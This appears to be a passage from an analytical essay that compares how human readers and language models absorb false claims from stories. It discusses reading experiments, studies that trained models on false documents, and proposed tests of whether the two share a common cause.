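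### Different errors can mislead as well

People and models may also share more than their answers suggest. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows a distinction from linguistics between *competence*, what a system knows, and *performance*, what it does on a given occasion. For example, babies stare longer at an object that appears to float than at one with something under it, so they seem to know about gravity. They still drop their favourite toys because they can't control their hands well.

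Sometimes the difference remains under a fairer test. Researchers who suspected that only their vocal tracts kept chimpanzees from speaking raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with human parents and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Firestone recommends the same approach for machines, which is to remove the obstacles that affect only one side of the comparison and then check whether the difference remains.

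Leakage can reflect missing knowledge or a failure to use existing knowledge. A reader who names Moscow as Russia's capital before the story and St. Petersburg after it still has the knowledge but fails to use it. The same is probably true of a model that follows a false statement in its prompt while its internal activity marks the statement as false. But a model trained on thousands of documents about the false claim may no longer have the correct answer. Equal rates of wrong answers would not reveal this difference.

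The philosopher Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors*, describes *anthropofabulation*, a bias toward judging other minds against an inflated idea of human ability. He leaves language out of his discussion, but leakage is a good example. If someone says that a model can't really understand fiction because it sometimes takes a story's claims as fact, they are comparing it with a reader who never does. The reading experiments show that such readers are rare. Correcting this inflated idea of human readers is perhaps the most secure use of the human baseline, since it requires no assumption about how models work.

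Buckner also thinks people undercount how much experience human learning takes. Human vision takes in some 10 to 12 images a second, so a baby who plays with a new toy for ten minutes gets 6,000 to 7,200 views of it, and the brain may replay them during sleep. He concludes that tens of thousands of examples would be a fairer count than one lesson. This weakens the contrast between a reader who learns a false claim from one sentence and a model that needs thousands of documents, but doesn't remove it, because readers take most quizzes within minutes of the story, with no night's sleep in between.

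Researchers can also apply a double standard when they interpret the errors. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) points out that it is easy to excuse people's mistakes as lapses in performance while treating a model's mistakes as proof that it lacks the ability. If a tired student who calls the Atlantic the largest ocean still counts as knowing that it is the Pacific, a model that makes the same mistake after a misleading prompt may deserve the same allowance.

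Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, divide this kind of unfairness into two errors. The first, *auxiliary oversight*, is to assume that a model failed a test because it lacks the ability, when something else caused the failure. They describe a study in which people did better than models on sentences with nested clauses. The people had received instructions, practice and feedback, and the models had received none. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

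Obstacles can also arise inside a model. Millière and Rathkopf cite work on small networks that learned a general method for a type of addition but kept making mistakes because previously memorised answers interfered with it. Leakage from a prompt may work similarly. When Cheng and colleagues disabled the route that carried an irrelevant statement into the answer, the model could recover the right answer, so it had the knowledge it needed, like the reader who knows about Moscow.

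The second error, *mechanistic chauvinism*, is to dismiss a model's method merely because people don't use it. A model that separated fiction from fact in a way no human does would still be separating them, as long as its method worked on new stories. Millière and Rathkopf accept that research has to start from human abilities, which are the best-understood examples. They want researchers to use those abilities as a guide to what to look for, and to drop that guide where models turn out to work differently.

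These warnings apply both to claims that models resemble people and to claims that they don't. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) pairs the familiar mistake of anthropomorphism with what the primatologist Frans de Waal called *anthropodenial*, a refusal to see human-like traits that are there. Millière and Rathkopf likewise conclude that a model's successes and failures are both open to reinterpretation. So whether a model mixes up fictional and factual premises twice as often as people do or exactly as often, the rate alone doesn't settle whether it shares a process with them.

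### The case for a common cause

A good case for a common cause starts with the conditions in which people and models learn. Most factual statements that either encounters are true, so accepting them without checking usually works.

The experiment by Houghton and colleagues gives a rough idea of how well it pays. Compared with a neutral version of the story, a true statement raised correct answers by about 21 percentage points, and a false one lowered them by about 9. If *p* is the share of a story's claims that are true, readers break even when:

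20.8 × *p* = 9.4 × (1 − *p*), which gives *p* ≈ 0.31

By this count, readers gain from trusting a story as long as at least about a third of its claims about the real world are true. The calculation overstates the benefit of trust because it treats a false answer as no worse than a blank, and the false statements also led readers to give many false answers where they would otherwise have left a blank. Even so, most realistic novels must be far above the break-even point, so it is sensible for readers to trust their geography, even though it will occasionally mislead them.

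Models face a similar pressure because they are trained to predict the next word, and the earlier part of a document is usually the best guide to the later part. If a novel puts the Russian government in St. Petersburg on page 10, it will probably still be there on page 200, so a model that keeps it there will predict the text well. This works because texts are mostly consistent, even when their claims are false, whereas trusting a text works for readers only because texts are mostly true. Both policies lead to the same error when a false claim appears in an otherwise ordinary story.

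Models may also share people's errors because they learn from what people write, including the mistakes. Many people assume that Louisville is the capital of Kentucky, so some of them have presumably written as much, and a model trained on their text may be more likely to give the same wrong answer. People and models could then fail on the same questions because they learned from the same material, even if they process it differently. A model can also learn about human errors from descriptions of them, as Gemini apparently did with optical illusions. Learning from human text is therefore a reason to expect similar errors, but those errors don't prove that the underlying process is similar.

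The remaining argument for a shared cause is that people and language models both rely on learned associations. The word "Russia" is associated with "Moscow", a recent story adds a link to "St. Petersburg", and the stronger link determines the answer. Stated this generally, the argument applies to almost any system that learns from examples, so it needs a more specific test.

### An experiment on everyday reasoning

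The most detailed evidence for shared associations comes from *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, which looked inside models and compared their answers with people's. The researchers gave 142 people and 46 models short problems about everyday events, each with two possible endings. In one, coffee is on the table, someone turns on the stove, and the coffee gets either warmer or colder. People correctly chose "colder" 79% of the time. When the researchers changed the coffee to stew, fewer than 1% did. The logic is the same, but people evidently associate stew with stoves.

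People were right about 71% of the time on the main set of 433 problems. Those who got a problem wrong had nearly four times the odds of getting it wrong again when they saw it later, so their mistakes were not just lapses of attention. Across 22 groups of problems, difficulty for people had a correlation of 0.89 with difficulty for Gemma 4 12B, the model that matched them best. The match was weaker for single problems. On a separate set, in which only an irrelevant object changed, the correlation was 0.40, so the model's answers accounted for about 16% of the variation in people's answers.

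The researchers then looked at the model's *attention heads*, the components that carry information from one word to another. They found some that responded mostly to irrelevant content, such as whether a painting or a mountain was to the north, and others that responded mostly to the relation that decided the answer, such as north or south. Switching off the content heads made the model's answers much less like people's, while switching off the relation heads had a smaller effect than switching off random heads.

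This is better evidence than a matching error rate, because it identifies what makes the model behave like people. But the researchers could not directly examine their human participants' internal processing. Content heads make the model human-like, but inferring from this that people also match patterns is the kind of reasoning that Guest and Martin criticise. The paper acknowledges that inconsistent answers could also come from an abstract ability that people use only some of the time. The amount of matching detail supports the inference here, as the content heads predicted which problems people would get wrong even after the researchers controlled for how common the words were and how predictable they were under a simpler model.

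A bigger problem for leakage is that the errors go in the opposite direction. People read that the stew is on the table but set that aside in favour of what usually happens to stew. This is close to knowledge intrusion, whereas in leakage the text overrides old knowledge. Relying strongly on familiar patterns would, if anything, protect a reader from an unfamiliar false claim.

The experiment fits one feature of leakage, which is that people and models both take on plausible false claims more easily than implausible ones. If both judge a claim by how well it matches familiar patterns, they should accept "the Atlantic is the largest ocean" and reject "Pluto is the largest planet". The study doesn't show why a claim from a story would later be mistaken for knowledge, because its participants had the relevant text in front of them and nobody asked them about the real world.

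The similarity to human errors may also be a feature of weaker models. DeepSeek-R1 solved 90% of the problems correctly and GPT-5.2 solved 87%, well above people's scores, and their answers resembled people's less. If leakage follows the same pattern, stronger models will leak less than readers do, and their remaining errors will be less like readers' errors.

### Remembering the source

Readers can remember where they learned something (source memory), and they read for a purpose. Models appear to lack one or both of these. A missing element weakens the comparison if it helps cause people to confuse fiction with fact, or if its absence causes models to do so. Otherwise, the difference has no bearing on this error.

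Source memory is the difference people most often raise between human readers and language models, but it seems to matter least in the standard experiments. It did not protect the older children Fazio and Marsh tested from the error. It may help readers more after several weeks, when some remember the claim but not the book.

A model with the story in its prompt has direct access to the source, so forgetting can't explain a leak. When the unmodified Qwen3-8B reasoned from a false statement, it usually named the prompt as its source. Source memory therefore matters little when readers are quizzed immediately or when models have the story in their prompt, and a difference in source memory is no reason to think that the causes differ.

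The models trained by Slocum and colleagues could rarely identify which of their beliefs came from the false documents. This inability may not have caused the false beliefs, but it makes them harder to undo. A reader who hears that a novelist invented the geography can think back over what she learned from the book, but a model can't do this without a record of where its beliefs came from.

### Remembering the occasion

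A reader may also remember the episodic context, meaning when and where she read something. Gander and colleagues suggest that this can help people recognise fiction. For example, someone who remembers sitting in an armchair with a particular novel can work out that a claim came from it. Memory of the story's events is less useful, because in studies they review, people who read the same story labelled as fact or as fiction later remembered it with similar clarity and visual detail.

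Marsh and colleagues' study of people with dementia suggests that the ability to form episodic memories does more to cause leakage than to prevent it, at least in the short term. Episodic memory is therefore a better candidate than source memory for a cause of the human error. If models have nothing like episodic memory, that is a more serious difference than if they lack source memory.

When a story is in the prompt, a language model has something like a person's memory of reading it. The context window holds the complete story after a single reading, and the model can use any part of it. This record doesn't include where or when the reading took place, but it keeps a recently encountered claim available when the question comes, which is what matters here.

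In ordinary training, each document slightly changes the weights, and the model keeps no separate record of having read it. This may be why a single sentence can mislead a reader, while Slocum and colleagues usually needed thousands of documents to change a model's answer. Without such a record, the model also has nothing to trace a false claim back to. Leakage after training therefore probably differs from the reader's error in how the claim is learned, even if the final answer is the same.

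People can reach a similar state more slowly. Gander and colleagues point out that after many encounters with the same information, people may forget where they first met it and keep only the general fact. A better human comparison for a trained model would be someone who has seen a false claim, such as that quicksand swallows people whole, in dozens of films over many years. The single-story experiments don't measure the effect of this repeated exposure.

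### Reading for a purpose

The pleasure of a story and the task a reader has set herself are both parts of motivated reading, and they are easy to confuse. There is little evidence that pleasure causes the factual errors, and the comparison of stories with lists in *Learning misinformation from fictional sources* counts against it. In *Oswald Assassinates Lincoln*, Braasch, Blair and Kreuz ask directly whether readers pick up more errors when they are lost in a story, but the idea has less support than its popularity suggests.

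Absorption in a story may influence beliefs about oneself more than factual beliefs. *Empowering Stories* reports that absorption in a story with a strong protagonist increases people's belief that they control their own lives. No stored fact contradicts this belief, as one would a false claim about the capital of Russia, and the whole plot can support it. A model's failure to reproduce this effect would not show that it handles facts differently from people.

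A reader's task clearly changes the leakage effect, as Rapp and colleagues found when they asked students to correct a story. For a model, the counterpart of that task is the instruction in the prompt. A model told to continue a story, summarise it or correct its mistakes should treat the same false claim differently in each case. Researchers could easily give each instruction to a different copy of a model, follow it with the same quiz and see whether the leakage effect changes as it does in people.

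During ordinary training, a model predicts the next word of a novel in the same way as it predicts the next word of an encyclopedia, and it is never required to correct either. An experiment by Slocum and colleagues suggests that this matters. They told a model to pretend that false claims were true, and the false belief disappeared once they removed the instruction. If the task does matter, trained models resemble readers who have no reason to check what they read, and the lack of a checking task could be part of the cause of the error in both.

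### What happens when the conditions change

Researchers can learn more about the cause of an error by changing the conditions than by comparing error rates. The rate depends heavily on how plausible the claims are, how the researchers score the answers and, for a trained model, how many documents they train it on. Researchers with enough freedom to adjust these could get almost any model to match the human rate. It is harder for a model to match people's responses to several changes at once without sharing some of the process behind them.

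A simple ratio shows how much a match is worth:

weight of a match = chance of the match if the cause is shared ÷ chance of the match if the causes differ

Suppose false stories would be certain to raise errors in both people and models if the cause were shared, and 80% likely to do so if the causes were different. Finding that both make more errors would then multiply the odds of a shared cause by only 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25. Now suppose a model's response to a warning has an 80% chance of matching people's if the cause is shared, and a 40% chance if not. A match would double the odds of a shared cause, and five independent matches would multiply them by 32. A mismatch would divide the odds by three, because its chance is 20% if the cause is shared and 60% if not. These probabilities are only illustrative, but they show why a pattern of responses can be much better evidence about the cause than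 a single error rate.

The table lists the responses measured so far. Most of the model results come from tasks that only partly resemble reading a story.

| Change | Effect in people | Effect in models | What a comparison still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | A general warning did not reduce errors from stories | Notices on training documents hardly weakened plausible false claims. On word lists in the prompt, a warning cut false recognition by about 5 points | A warning before a story in the prompt |
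| Fact-checking | Correcting the story cut the effect from about 15 points to 4 | Longer reasoning reversed a trained model's position in at most 10% of cases. Step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4o's accuracy after an irrelevant premise from 65% to 75% | A model that corrects the story before it takes the quiz |
| Delay | A false narrative became more persuasive over two weeks | Time alone changes nothing. With other trials in between, models were poor at telling their own words from supplied ones | Unrelated text after a story in the prompt, or unrelated training after training on a story |
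| Prior knowledge | Knowing the answer two weeks earlier gave no protection, but readers resisted blatant errors | Training instilled plausible claims more easily than absurd ones | The same claims for both, with a check of what each knew beforehand |
| Fiction label | A label did not change how people read. Fantasy settings reduced errors | Models trained on labelled documents called the claims fictional 9% of the time, against 15% without labels | The same realistic story with and without a label, then a quiz |

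It is unclear how large an effect fantasy settings have. The article in The Conversation describes the effect as large, while Braasch and colleagues call a less plausible setting only mildly effective. A fantasy setting also changes the content of the whole story, so it is more than a label.

Warnings seem to fail for both people and trained models, but probably for different reasons. A general warning doesn't keep readers checking what they read, while a notice on a training document does little to help a model predict the text below it. People and models can therefore respond to warnings in the same way, or make errors at the same rate, from different causes.

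People and models match more closely in how prior knowledge affects them. In experiments by Fazio, Brashier and colleagues, prior knowledge did not protect people from the effect of repeated false statements. Models also take on claims that contradict what they had learned, and do so more readily when the claims are plausible. However, most theories of learning would predict a preference for plausible claims, so this match is also weak evidence of a shared cause.

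The clearest mismatch is in fact-checking, which helps readers more than any other task they were given but barely helped the trained models. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the models checked facts only after training had changed their stored knowledge. The results from prompts look more like the human ones. Reasoning step by step helped GPT-4o ignore an irrelevant premise, presumably because its stored knowledge was still intact and it had more opportunity to use it. This is some reason to think that leakage from a prompt resembles readers' errors more than leakage from training does.

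Better tests would use the changes that had surprising effects on readers. People picked up more errors from stories when they heard them slowly or when the false claims were in red. Most theories of careful reading would predict the opposite, so a model that responded as people did would be stronger evidence of a shared cause than one that ignored a warning. Slow speech has no obvious counterpart for a model, but bold type could stand in for red. Leakage would fall if bold type led the model to check the false claim, but would rise, as it does in people, if it only made the claim more prominent.

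Researchers can also intervene inside a model, as Cheng and colleagues did, which nobody can do to a reader. The nearest human equivalent is a disease that damages the ability to form new memories, and Alzheimer's disease does seem to reduce the errors that people take from stories. In both cases, disrupting whatever carries the new information makes the old answer more likely. The parallel is loose, because Alzheimer's disease damages much more than one route, and because any error that depends on new information should shrink when that information can't get through. Still, it suggests a more exact experiment, which would identify the components that carry a story's false claim into a model's answer and test whether they are most active on the claims that mislead readers most.
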